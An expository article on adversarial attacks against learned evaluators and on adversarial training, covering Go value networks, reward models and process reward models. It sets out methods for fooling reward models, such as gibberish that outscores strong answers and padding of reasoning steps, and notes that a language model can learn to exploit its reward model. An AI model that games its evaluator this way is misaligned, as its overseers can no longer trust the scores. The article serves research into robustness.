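# Training a Generator to Fool a Learned Evaluator: Attacks, Adversarial Training and Their Limits

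## Learned evaluators and the inputs that fool them

A learned evaluator is a neural network that assigns a score to an input. The score may stand for the chance of winning from a Go position, the quality of a chatbot's answer or the correctness of one line of a proof. Developers train such networks when computing the true score takes too much computation or when there is no formula for it. Other software then acts on the scores, as when a Go program picks its moves or a training algorithm pushes a language model towards answers that score well.

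Every learned evaluator makes mistakes. One way to find them is to train a second network, a generator, to produce inputs for the evaluator, and reward it more the larger the evaluator's error is. Developers can then retrain the evaluator on these inputs. Retraining usually makes the known errors rarer, but new attacks have often exposed others.

Each input $s$ has a true value $V^*(s)$, and the evaluator gives it a score $V(s)$. Training fits $V$ to $V^*$ on a limited set of examples. On every other input, the score is an extrapolation, and training doesn't guarantee that it is right.

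### Three evaluators and what they approximate

Modern Go programs follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a neural network has two outputs. One is a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and the other, the output of the value network, is a number between 0 and 1. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, describe this number as the estimated win rate of the player to move, so a value under 0.5 means a losing position. A tree search looks some moves ahead and uses the value network to score the positions it reaches. Go has no chance or hidden information, so every position has a true value, which is the result under perfect play. Nobody can calculate that result for most positions on a full-size board, so the network learns to estimate it from the outcomes of games the program played against itself.

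A reward model scores a language model's answers. Its training data are comparisons: for a prompt $x$, an annotator has marked one answer, $y_w$, as better than another, $y_\ell$. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard loss for one comparison, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_\ell)\big)$$

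Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, its predicted chance of being better is 88%. Only the difference enters the loss, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The true value is the reward an answer would receive under human values. Bukharin and colleagues call it the "gold" reward, and outside synthetic experiments they can only approximate it, using human judges or a large language model.

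A process reward model scores reasoning one step at a time. The model in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) is a network that takes a question, the solution so far and the next step, and classifies that step as correct or incorrect. Logic and arithmetic determine whether a step is correct, but hiring experts to label every step by hand is expensive. Cheaper methods assume that a solution with the right final answer contains only correct steps, which is false when two mistakes cancel out or a bad argument happens to reach the right answer.

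### Adversarial states

An adversarial state is an input, found by search or by a generator, on which $V(s)$ is far from $V^*(s)$. This definition is broader than the usual one in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes an adversarial example as a modified test input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The textbook case is a photograph with imperceptibly altered pixels. An adversarial state need not resemble any ordinary input, and could be a page of gibberish that the reward model rates highly.

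Lan and colleagues applied the narrower notion to Go. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, which affect the win rate no more than a pass would. In one position, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo, a widely used Go program, finds the move. They then added stones at B19 and P1, which make no difference to who should win. With a search of 50 visits (positions examined before the move), KataGo now played E11, which saves four black stones but misses the much more valuable kill at E1, a mistake that amateurs can recognize. The immediate fault was in the policy output, which gave E1 such a low probability that the search failed to discover how good the move was.

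For the value network they set a separate test. Since $V^*$ is out of reach, a stronger player stands in for it, an "examiner" that searches with 800 visits. With $V_{\text{ex}}$ for the examiner's score, the altered position $s'$ is a successful attack if

$$|V(s) - V_{\text{ex}}(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad\text{and}\quad |V(s') - V_{\text{ex}}(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$$

while the examiner gives $s$ and $s'$ nearly the same win rate. So the value network must be right about the original position and wrong about the altered one, although the state of the game is the same. The thresholds $\eta$ fix how right and how wrong; Lan and colleagues suggest $\eta_{\text{adv}} = 0.5$ for a network that picks the wrong winner. The general name for whatever fills the examiner's role is the ground-truth check. It can be the rules of a game, a known answer, a second model or a human, and a claimed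 error is only as credible as the check behind it.

Attacks on reward models must be measured differently, because a reward score has no fixed zero and so its distance from a true value is meaningless. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reward model ranks answer $y_1$ above answer $y_2$ while the gold reward ranks them the other way round. This can happen by chance when the two answers are similar, so in their synthetic experiments they added a stricter test, in which $y_1$ must score above the average ordinary answer on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below it on the gold reward.

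The sign of the error also matters. An evaluator overrates an input if $V(s) > V^*(s)$ and underrates it if $V(s) < V^*(s)$. In Go, every error does both, since a score that is too high for Black is too low for White. Elsewhere the two errors have different consequences, because software that picks high-scoring options tends to select overrated inputs and avoid underrated ones. Underrating a good answer causes a loss that is easy to miss. If a bad answer is overrated enough, however, the software will pick it, and a language model trained on the score will produce more answers like it.

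Some overrated inputs are crude. Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a subtler case, in which a language model learned to pad its solutions during training. 40% of its reward came from the average score of its reasoning steps and 60% from a verdict on the solution. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several lines. Padding a flawed solution with correct steps raises the average score without fixing the mistake. One wrong step among 5 gives an average of 0.8, while one among 20 gives 0.95.

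### Why a low average error says little about the worst case

Developers normally judge an evaluator by its average error on a test sample from the same source $D$ as the training data. What matters to an attacker is the largest error anywhere:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,|V(s)-V^*(s)| \quad\text{versus}\quad \max_s\,|V(s)-V^*(s)|$$

The average error weights each input by how often it occurs under $D$, so an input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing, however wrong its score. The average can therefore approach zero while the maximum error stays as large as the scale allows.

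Random sampling rarely finds the failures of a good evaluator. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), classifiers that screened story continuations for injuries missed 2 or 3 injuries in 100,033 fresh examples. An evaluator that is wrong on 0.003% of ordinary inputs fails about once in 33,000, so a tester has to sample and label about 100,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding even one failure. Random sampling is also nearly useless for comparing two good evaluators. The best and worst of the four classifiers in that project differed by a single miss, which is no evidence that one is better than the other.

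The rate also depends on the denominator. A miss was possible only on the 2,447 of those examples that contained an injury, so 3 misses is a rate of about one in 800. The same classifier will produce more misses on a source that contains more injuries.

Now let software choose inputs by their score. Suppose it draws $n$ candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, and suppose (this is the pessimistic part) that each faulty input is so overrated that it outscores every honest candidate. The chance of ending up with a faulty one is

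$$1-(1-0.00003)^n$$

This is 0.003% for a single candidate, 3% for 1,000 candidates, and 95% for 100,000. The evaluator and its average error on ordinary inputs are the same in all three cases.

Random sampling is also about the weakest way to search for inputs that fool an evaluator. Training a generator makes its high-scoring outputs more frequent with each update, so it can move from slightly overrated inputs to badly overrated ones, including inputs that the ordinary source would never supply. Even people beat random sampling by a wide margin. Using a rewriting tool, the contractors in the injury project needed 13 minutes per failure against the classifier before its adversarial training.

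*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns against counting on evaluators' worst-case performance to improve along with their average performance. Image classifiers were still vulnerable nearly a decade after adversarial examples were first described in 2013, and Go programs far stronger than any human also turned out to be vulnerable. The essay acknowledges that pre-training has made image classifiers more robust, and that many weaknesses may come from a general lack of capability and disappear as systems improve. But a good average score is no evidence that these weaknesses have disappeared, and only an attack can test whether they have.

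### Attackers and what they know

The generator, also called the attacker or adversary, is the network trained to produce inputs that the evaluator scores wrongly. A frozen evaluator stays unchanged while the generator trains. Juneja and colleagues, for instance, freeze one network for five updates while the other trains, and then swap. Adversarial training retrains the evaluator on inputs that an attacker found, with corrected labels. An adaptive attacker then trains against the retrained evaluator, either from scratch or by continuing its earlier training. Testing the defence only against the old attacks is an easy test, because the evaluator has already trained on them.

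Attackers also differ in what they know about their target, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few outsiders are in that position, but the assumption is useful for testing the worst case.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, and can at most submit inputs and read the results.
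- A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and may know the architecture but not the weights.

Definitions of "black box" vary. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls an attacker who can query the evaluator "gray-box" and reserves "black box" for one who has only a general idea of the evaluation method.

Knowing the evaluator's weights helps an attacker most with images, because pixel values vary continuously and the attacker can compute which small change to each pixel moves the score fastest. Lan and colleagues point out that gradient-based attacks do not apply directly to Go boards and sentences, which are made of discrete units. A generator that learns by trial and error can learn from the evaluator's scores alone, without the gradient.

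Developers and independent researchers build such generators to test an evaluator before others rely on it, or to use the errors they find to harden it. Someone who wants to get bad content past a filter can build one too. A language model trained against a reward model can also learn to exploit it, even if no one planned that.

### The difference from generative adversarial networks

The best-known pairing of a generator with an evaluator has another purpose. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that produces realistic data, such as images of handwritten digits. Their generator turns random noise into a sample. A second network, the discriminator, takes a sample $x$ and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that it came from the real data and not from the generator. The two train in alternation as opponents in a minimax game, the discriminator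 to label samples correctly and the generator to make it mislabel them. Goodfellow and colleagues compare them to the police and a team of counterfeiters. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probability densities of real and generated samples. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the densities are equal and the ratio is 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the game's only optimum, on the idealised assumption of networks with unlimited capacity. The discriminator is by then no better than a coin toss, and the generator is the product.

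Unlike the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that searches for an evaluator's errors has no data distribution to match, and for a developer who wants a better evaluator, the evaluator is the product. Labels are also harder to get. Every sample from a GAN's generator is fake by construction, so its label is known automatically, but a reasoning step meant to fool a checker may be correct. In that case, the checker was right to accept it and the generator has not found an error.

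In Juneja and colleagues' scoring, the generator gains a point for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts, gets zero for a wrong step that the model rejects, and loses a point for any correct step. The process reward model gains a point for a right verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. When it rejects a correct step, both networks lose a point, so the game is not zero-sum as it is in a generative adversarial network. The scoring therefore trains the generator only towards steps that the model overrates. Rejecting a correct step is also an evaluator error, but the generator loses a point when it finds one.

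## How the attacking generator is trained and its finds confirmed

An attack on an evaluator runs in a loop. The generator turns an input $z$ into a candidate $s = g_\theta(z)$, where $\theta$ is the generator's weights. The frozen evaluator scores the candidate, and a training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ based on the score. When the loop ends, the attacker collects the most suspicious candidates and must use something other than the evaluator to determine which of them are errors.

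The generator's input $z$ depends on the task. For whole images or game levels, it is a list of random numbers, so each draw gives a different output. Against a reward model, it is a user's prompt, and the generator writes an answer. The generator of Juneja and colleagues receives a correct reasoning step and corrupts it. In a two-player game, the attacker receives the current position and outputs one move, so an adversarial state develops over many turns and depends on how the attacked program replies.

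### The objective, and what happens when a part is missing

In general form, the attacker wants

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[V(g_\theta(z)) - \tilde V(g_\theta(z))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_\theta(z)\in\mathcal{S}$$

Here $V$ is the evaluator's score, $\tilde V$ is an estimate of the true value $V^*$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of legal or plausible inputs. This version of the objective targets overrated inputs, and swapping $V$ and $\tilde V$ makes it target underrated ones. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so the two terms need a common scale before they can be compared. Many attacks drop one part of the objective, and some of them don't compensate for it.

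If the training objective omits the evaluator's score, the generator learns to produce legal inputs of low true value, which is easy and mostly useless. In Go, for example, lost positions are plentiful, and a decent value network already scores nearly all of them as lost.

Without an estimate of true value, the generator finds inputs with extreme scores, and many of those scores are correct. *The Minimum Value State Problem in Actor-Critic Networks* (Velasquez, Alkhouri and colleagues, 2022) searched for board positions to which a game-playing network assigns the lowest possible value. In one of them, a checkers position with Black to move, Black has fewer pieces and White holds the main diagonal and the edges of the board, so Black is losing and the low score is correct. The position was still useful because the goal was to train an agent on difficult positions. Someone would have to check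 the search's output before using it as a list of the network's errors.

Without the legality constraint, the generator can produce inputs for which the evaluator's score is meaningless. A checkers board with thirteen black pieces has no true value, so no score for it can be wrong. Similarly, Bontrager and Togelius (2020) note in *Fully Differentiable Procedural Content Generation through Generative Playing Networks*, drawing on earlier work, that following an image classifier's gradient towards the input that activates it most strongly usually leads to a random pattern. Whether such a pattern counts as a find depends on which inputs the evaluator will receive in use. A road camera will hardly ever photograph static, but a language model in training can output any string, so gibberish is a fair test of a reward model.

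Plausibility is often a matter of degree, in which case a penalty works better than a hard constraint. The attacker adds $\lambda \log p(s)$ to the objective, where $p(s)$ is the probability of the input under a model of ordinary data. A large $\lambda$ keeps the candidates ordinary and probably harmless, while a small one lets them become strange enough that a human judge may not be able to label them.

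None of this stops the generator from producing the same input every time. That may be fine for an attacker who needs only one failure, but a developer who wants material for retraining needs many different errors. So most designs also reward variety.

### Gradients through the evaluator

The most direct way to train the generator is to treat it and the evaluator as one long network. If the evaluator's weights are available and the generator's output is continuous, the chain rule gives the effect of every generator weight on the score:

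$$\nabla_\theta V(g_\theta(z)) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=g_\theta(z)}\,\frac{\partial g_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the direction in which changing the input raises the score fastest. The second converts that direction into changes to the generator's weights, so these changes don't have to be found by trial and error.

Bontrager and Togelius built Generative Playing Networks on this principle, though their generator aims for moderate difficulty rather than errors. It designs levels for a simple dungeon game in which the player must collect a key and open a door without being killed by monsters. The generator takes 512 random numbers and outputs a map of 12 by 16 tiles, with a probability for each of 14 possible objects on every tile. Because these probabilities vary smoothly with the generator's weights, the gradient can pass through the map.

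An agent learns to play the levels. It has a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic $Q$, which predicts the final reward after each action. The estimated value of a level is the average over actions:

$$U(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a)$$

The agent gets a reward of $1-n/N$ for winning at step $n$ and $-1+n/N$ for losing, with $N$ as the step limit, so a quick win is worth nearly 1 and a quick death nearly −1. A level that the game engine cannot load, because it has no door for instance, counts as −1. The generator minimises

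$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[U(G(z))^2\big]$$

which is smallest when the critic predicts a reward of zero, roughly an even contest. If the critic expects a loss, the gradient pushes the generator towards easier levels, and if it expects a win, towards harder ones. Early in training the agent loses almost everywhere, so generator and agent pull in the same direction, and they become opponents only once the agent starts to win.

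Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, so in a long game the final result would barely affect the value the critic assigns to the opening frame. Because the generator produces only opening frames, Bontrager and Togelius switched discounting off and changed the critic's update to average over the policy's possible actions.

The agent first trained for 20 million steps on the five human-designed levels. Training then alternated between a million steps of play and ten generator updates, followed by 90 updates that served only to make the generated levels differ more from one another. Half of the agent's episodes still used human-designed levels, and the generator was also trained to reconstruct those levels, which steered it away from producing noise.

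The agent's average reward on generated levels settled at −0.018, almost exactly on target, and 11% of the levels failed to load. Removing either the reconstruction exercise or the diversity updates raised the failure rate to 26%. Of six randomly selected levels generated after 50 million frames, four were playable, one loaded but had no solution, and one failed. The playable ones would be very easy for a person. The levels had gone from complicated and unsolvable to simple over training, although the hope was that they would grow harder as the agent improved. Bontrager and Togelius conclude that the agent never learned a general way to play.

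The change in the critic during training matters more for attacks on evaluators. Early on, it correctly valued impossible levels at −1. As the generator produced fewer of them, the critic's estimates for those that remained gradually rose. Bontrager and Togelius think forgetting is a more likely cause than the later levels being more exotic. The generator's loss is zero for a fair level and also for an impossible one that the critic wrongly values at zero, so its objective doesn't distinguish between them. A generator can therefore settle on its evaluator's mistakes even when it isn't trained to fool the evaluator, and here only the game engine and the results of actual play could correct those mistakes.

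### Searching a pretrained generative model

An attacker can also keep the generator's weights fixed and search its latent space, the space of possible inputs $z$. This works if a generative model that produces realistic data already exists, because then almost any $z$ gives a plausible output.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used this method against image classifiers. Developers had built the defences of the time to withstand small alterations to a real image. Song and colleagues made new images from scratch, with a GAN that takes a label as well as random numbers, so that it can draw a 3 on request. Starting from a random point $z^0$, they looked for a nearby $z$ that minimises a sum of three losses. With $y_s$ for the digit that the image should show, $x=g(z,y_s)$ for the image itself and $y_t$ for the digit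 that the classifier $f$ should mistake it for, the sum is

$$-\log f(y_t\mid x)\;+\;\lambda_1 P(z)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid x)$$

The first term rewards fooling the target. The penalty $P(z)$ is the average distance by which the $m$ latent coordinates move beyond $\epsilon$ from their starting values. It encourages variety, since without it the search might end at the same image every time. The last term rewards images that a second classifier $c$ recognises as the intended digit, so $c$ serves as a stand-in for the true label.

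Why should a small step in latent space be enough? Song and colleagues offer an argument for an idealised case. Suppose that near $z^0$ the classifier's score is roughly linear in the latent coordinates, with weights $w_i$. If the attacker moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction, the score changes by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^m |w_i|$$

Each contribution is tiny, but there are $m$ of them and they all have the same sign.

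The attack got past defences that stop small alterations. One classifier of handwritten digits had a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of test images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter its output. Yet 88.8% of the newly generated images fooled it and still looked like the intended digit to human judges. This didn't violate the guarantee, which covered only small changes to existing images. Against another digit classifier, hardened by adversarial training, the best published small-alteration attack succeeded 10.4% of the time and the latent search 85.2%. Song and colleagues warn that these two rates are not directly comparable, because their attack had to produce one particular wrong answer but could change the image by any amount.

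A fixed generative model can produce only the kinds of images it has already learned to generate. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes an attack that fine-tunes the generator's weights to fool the target classifier. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as the latent search. When the defender retrained the classifier on the attacker's images, the latent search quickly stopped working, but the fine-tuned generator kept succeeding. Fine-tuning requires computation up front, but each new adversarial image then takes only one pass through the network, whereas the latent search has to solve a new optimisation problem for every image.

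Latent search can work without the target's weights. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) presents a version that searches the latent vectors of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic images, using only a limited number of queries to the target. An attacker can also create images that fool a classifier whose weights are available, then try them on one whose weights are hidden. Song and colleagues tried this with images that human judges had approved. At most 22.9% of the images fooled a classifier they were not made for, and at most 37.0% did when the attack also added a little noise.

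The search can also run over starting conditions. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports a method for finding situations where a trained agent fails catastrophically, when such failures are too rare for random testing. A second network learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, partly using data gathered while the agent was still in training. Testers then try the conditions with the highest predicted risk first. In two test domains, this found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing. The predictor doesn't need to be accurate, because a false alarm wastes only one run of the simulator, and that run shows whether the agent fails.

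### Discrete inputs and hidden weights

Text and board positions are made up of whole words and stones, so a step along the gradient seldom produces a legal input.

For small networks with known weights, a solver can do the search instead. Velasquez and colleagues rewrote a whole value network as an integer program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables represents the board, and each layer of the network has its own set. Constraints encode the rules, such as a maximum number of black pieces, no more than one piece per square, and no ordinary checkers piece on the far row. The solver then looks for the legal board with the lowest value.

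They also proved that the exact problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. The proof turns any graph into a small network whose lowest-value input marks the largest set of points with no two connected, and finding that set is a classic hard problem. Most of their network's units compute $\max(0,x)$, and an exact solution needs a yes-or-no variable for each of these units, over 100,000 in total. In practice they replaced each unit with a variable $r$, where $r\ge 0$ and $r\ge x$, and had the solver keep all the $r$ small while lowering the value. This runs in under a minute, but the two aims can conflict, so the resulting board isn't guaranteed to have the lowest value.

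Large language models are far too big for this, and the attacker often has no access to the weights. Reinforcement learning needs only the evaluator's score. The generator produces several candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The same approach works in games, where victim-play trains an adversary against a frozen opponent and learns only from the adversary's moves.

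Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, give an extreme example. Their generator is a language model that answers user prompts. Before the reward model sees an answer, a fixed mapping replaces every token (a word or piece of a word) by another, so that a sensible sentence turns into nonsense. In one version the mapping is a random shuffle of the vocabulary. For each prompt the generator writes eight answers, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward $R_i$ relative to the group:

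$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. With 64 prompts in a batch, each round of training uses 512 scores and no other information about the target.

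The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Before training, the shuffled answers had an average score of −18.15. Afterwards the average was +43.78, against +17.48 for answers written by GPT-5, and each of the 800 test answers outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The high-scoring text mixed fragments in several languages with repeated programming terms. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model gives very high scores to particular kinds of nonsense, which the generator had to find, rather than to nonsense in general.

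The attack uses neither an estimate of true value nor a plausibility term. It can work without them because it searches shuffled text, which is almost always worthless as an answer, so a high score is nearly always an error. In principle, the generator could have learned to undo the shuffle by writing tokens that the mapping turns into good English. Instead, training produced gibberish that scored higher than good English.

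### Reading the target's internal state

In a game, an attacker who has the opponent's weights still cannot simply use the gradient, because a move's effect depends on how the game responds and what the opponent does later. The white-box adversarial policy in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) still learns by trial and error, but it uses the weights to observe the target's internal state, along with the game, at every step.

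It can read up to three things: the probabilities that the target assigns to its possible actions, the target's estimate of its own prospects, and the activations in the last layer of the target's network. The action probabilities amount to a glimpse of the opponent's next move. The value estimate helps because the game is close to zero-sum. What is good for one side is bad for the other, so

$$V_{\text{adv}}(s)\approx -V_{\text{target}}(s)$$

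and the adversary can get a rough value function for itself by flipping a sign.

Casper and colleagues tested this in a simulated football game, with 20 frozen targets and 50 million time steps of training for each adversary. All three kinds of white-box adversary outperformed a black-box adversary that observed only the pitch. The two with access to the target's activations were as strong after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary was after 50 million. The party with such access will usually be the developer. Casper and colleagues count this faster training as an advantage for the defender and as an argument for giving outside auditors more than query access.

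White-box access helped less in their other experiments. In one, they trained adversaries to make GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produce toxic text. White-box adversaries did better after 90,000 training steps, but the black-box ones had caught up by 150,000. These adversaries also altered the model's activations directly, which nobody can do with a prompt, so a success doesn't prove that any text input would have the same effect. In a simulated running task, training an agent against a white-box adversary made it no more robust than training against a black-box one.

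### ReQueST: asking a human about hypothetical behaviour

Most of these attacks start from a finished evaluator. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Siddharth Reddy and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which searches for the evaluator's errors during training and has a human confirm each one. The evaluator is a model of what a user wants from an agent, such as a self-driving car. The user knows which situations are good and which are unsafe but can't write this down as a formula, and the user's time is limited. Learning from the agent's real behaviour can also be dangerous. *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues) gives the example of a car that would have to drive off a cliff to learn that it shouldn't.

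ReQueST gets round this by inventing the behaviour. It starts with two models trained on recorded data, one that generates starting states and one that predicts how the world responds to an action. Together they can produce a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions that never took place. The method searches for trajectories that maximise

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the two models and $J$ measures how much a label for it is likely to teach. The user then labels the trajectory with rewards, the reward model retrains on the labels, and the search begins again with the updated model.

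There are four versions of $J$, and each is suited to a different sort of gap:

- Maximising the predicted reward produces behaviour that the reward model considers excellent. If the user disagrees, the trajectory was overrated, and an agent trained on that reward would have learned to exploit it.
- Minimising the predicted reward produces behaviour that the model considers terrible. The user's label either confirms an unsafe state, which the agent never had to visit, or exposes an underrated one.
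- Maximising uncertainty looks for trajectories on which several reward networks, trained on the same labels, give different predictions.
- Maximising novelty looks for trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled, whatever their predicted reward.

Unlike the general objective, none of the four contains an estimate of true value. ReQueST leaves that to the user, who sees the trajectory after the search has finished. Some queries will therefore take up the user's time only to confirm what the model already predicted. The probability term keeps the other queries useful by steering the search away from trajectories that would be hard to label, such as one in which the car dissolves into coloured blocks.

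Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional navigation task and on Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees only images. Reward models trained with ReQueST transferred to new starting conditions significantly better than those trained with earlier methods. They also learned to recognise unsafe states without the agent entering any, and the queries corrected exploitable rewards before an agent acted on them. However, ReQueST had no advantage when the test used the same starting conditions as training. This fits how the method works, since invented trajectories fill gaps in the ordinary data that an agent doesn't reach if it stays within that data.

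In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward simulated the users and supplied the labels, so the labels contained no mistakes from carelessness or fatigue and no differences of opinion. Rahtz and colleagues later scaled the method to complex three-dimensional environments and found that it still worked when all the feedback came from real people.

### Confirming that a find is an error

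A check is needed even if the objective already contains an estimate of true value, because the estimate has errors of its own. What the generator maximises splits into two parts:

$$V(s)-\tilde V(s)=\big[V(s)-V^*(s)\big]+\big[V^*(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the evaluator's error, which the attacker is trying to find. The second is how much the estimate underrates the input. Both raise the generator's reward equally, so if the estimate is the weaker of the two networks, training will mostly turn up good inputs that the estimate scores too low. The final verdict should therefore come from a check that was not used in the search.

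| Ground-truth check | Cost per candidate | What it covers | Mistakes it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or a simulator | Very low to moderate | Legality, finished games, an agent's actual failures | Legal positions whose result depends on who plays on |
| Known answer | Almost nothing once collected | Questions with a stored answer | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Deeper search | Many evaluations | Games and other tasks with exact rules | Blind spots that the deeper search shares |
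| Disagreement between models | One or more extra evaluations | Anything the models can score | Errors that all the models make, and errors of the second model |
| Human label | Highest | Anything people can judge | Slips, and flaws too subtle for the judge to notice |

Rules are the best check when they settle the question. If an agent crashes in a simulator, that proves this agent crashes from that starting state. But rules often settle a narrower question than the attacker's. The game engine in Generative Playing Networks rejected levels without a door but accepted levels where the door was out of reach. In Go, the rules determine a winner only when the game is over, so someone has to play out a mid-game position to check it, and a weak player may lose from a winning position.

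A deeper search can serve as the check, as with the 800-visit examiner that Lan and colleagues used as a stand-in for the true value. It corrects mistakes that a few more moves of calculation would reveal, but it still relies on a value network at the end of each line. If that network has the same blind spot as the target, and the position stays misleading for longer than the search looks ahead, the search will repeat the target's mistake and the check will reject a genuine error. An attack's success rate doesn't include these missed errors.

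Lan and colleagues relied less on the examiner because they altered positions by adding stones that don't affect the outcome. The original and altered positions therefore have the same true value, so if the network scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong, and nobody has to solve the game to know it. This check is strict and takes little work, but it only covers inputs that differ from a known one by a change that is certain not to matter. With two added stones, the attack succeeded on over 90% of positions against the networks alone and on over 58% against programs that searched with 50 simulations.

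A second model is the usual choice for checking text because it can evaluate inputs of any kind. The attack on reward models by Bukharin and colleagues, for example, searches for answers that one model scores highly and others do not. Disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong but doesn't show which, and agreement proves even less because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

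Song and colleagues' image experiments indicate how many bad images a second model can miss. Their search pushed each image to fool the target and satisfy a second classifier. Human judges still rejected 13.4% of the images made against one of the guaranteed classifiers, including more than half of those meant to show a 1. Without the human judges, Song and colleagues would have reported a 100% success rate, because their method kept only images that the target misclassified. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes more generally that a second classifier's approval cannot ensure that an image looks realistic to people.

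That safeguard took 50,000 judgements for one target, because five crowd workers labelled each of 1,000 images for each of ten digits. The majority decided the label, and workers had an extra button for images that showed no digit. To test the workers, Song and colleagues had them label ordinary digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. Reading a digit takes a second or so and no training, but judging a long proof or a Go position takes an expert, so collecting as many labels for those would be infeasible.

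## How the evaluator is retrained on what the generator finds

Each time the evaluator is retrained, the generator has to look for new errors. Most difficulties with this process arise because each model learns only from the current version of the other.

### The min-max objective

Let $w$ be the evaluator's weights and $\ell$ a loss that grows with the distance between score and true value. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data source $D$. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the inputs that a generator chooses to make it as large as possible:

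$$\min_w\,\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\ell\big(V_w(g_\theta(z)),\,V^*(g_\theta(z))\big)\Big]$$

For any fixed $w$, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any generator can cause. The outer minimum picks the evaluator for which this worst-case loss is smallest. If an evaluator's worst-case loss is low, its loss is low against every generator the maximum ranges over, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

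Nobody wants an evaluator that handles only strange inputs, so developers add the ordinary loss. With $\rho$ as the share of adversarial data and $L_{\text{adv}}(w)$ as the inner maximum, the evaluator minimises

$$(1-\rho)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\ell(V_w(s),V^*(s))\big]+\rho\,L_{\text{adv}}(w)$$

Following this objective exactly would require training a new generator to its optimum after every small change to the evaluator. Training even one generator takes a lot of computation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained attackers for simulated robot games for 35 million iterations, while retraining the attacked agent took 10 million. Developers therefore train the generator and the evaluator in turns, each against a frozen copy of the other. This only approximates the objective, which requires an evaluator that accounts for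 how the generator will respond to it, because each retraining turn only reduces the evaluator's loss on what the last generator produced.

### One round of the loop

A round has five steps:

1. Freeze the evaluator and train the generator against it.
2. Draw many candidates from the generator and label them with the ground-truth check.
3. Put the labelled candidates in a store, together with the finds of earlier rounds.
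4. Retrain the evaluator on a mixture of the store and ordinary data.
5. Return to step 1 with the new evaluator.

In board games, the labelling can be automatic. Velasquez and colleagues use a solver to find positions with very low scores, and their agent starts every third training game from one of them. The result of the game becomes the training signal, supporting the low score after a loss and correcting it after a win, so nobody has to decide in advance whether the score was wrong. The solver produces only five positions at a time and then runs again on the updated network, so the positions reflect the network's current weaknesses.

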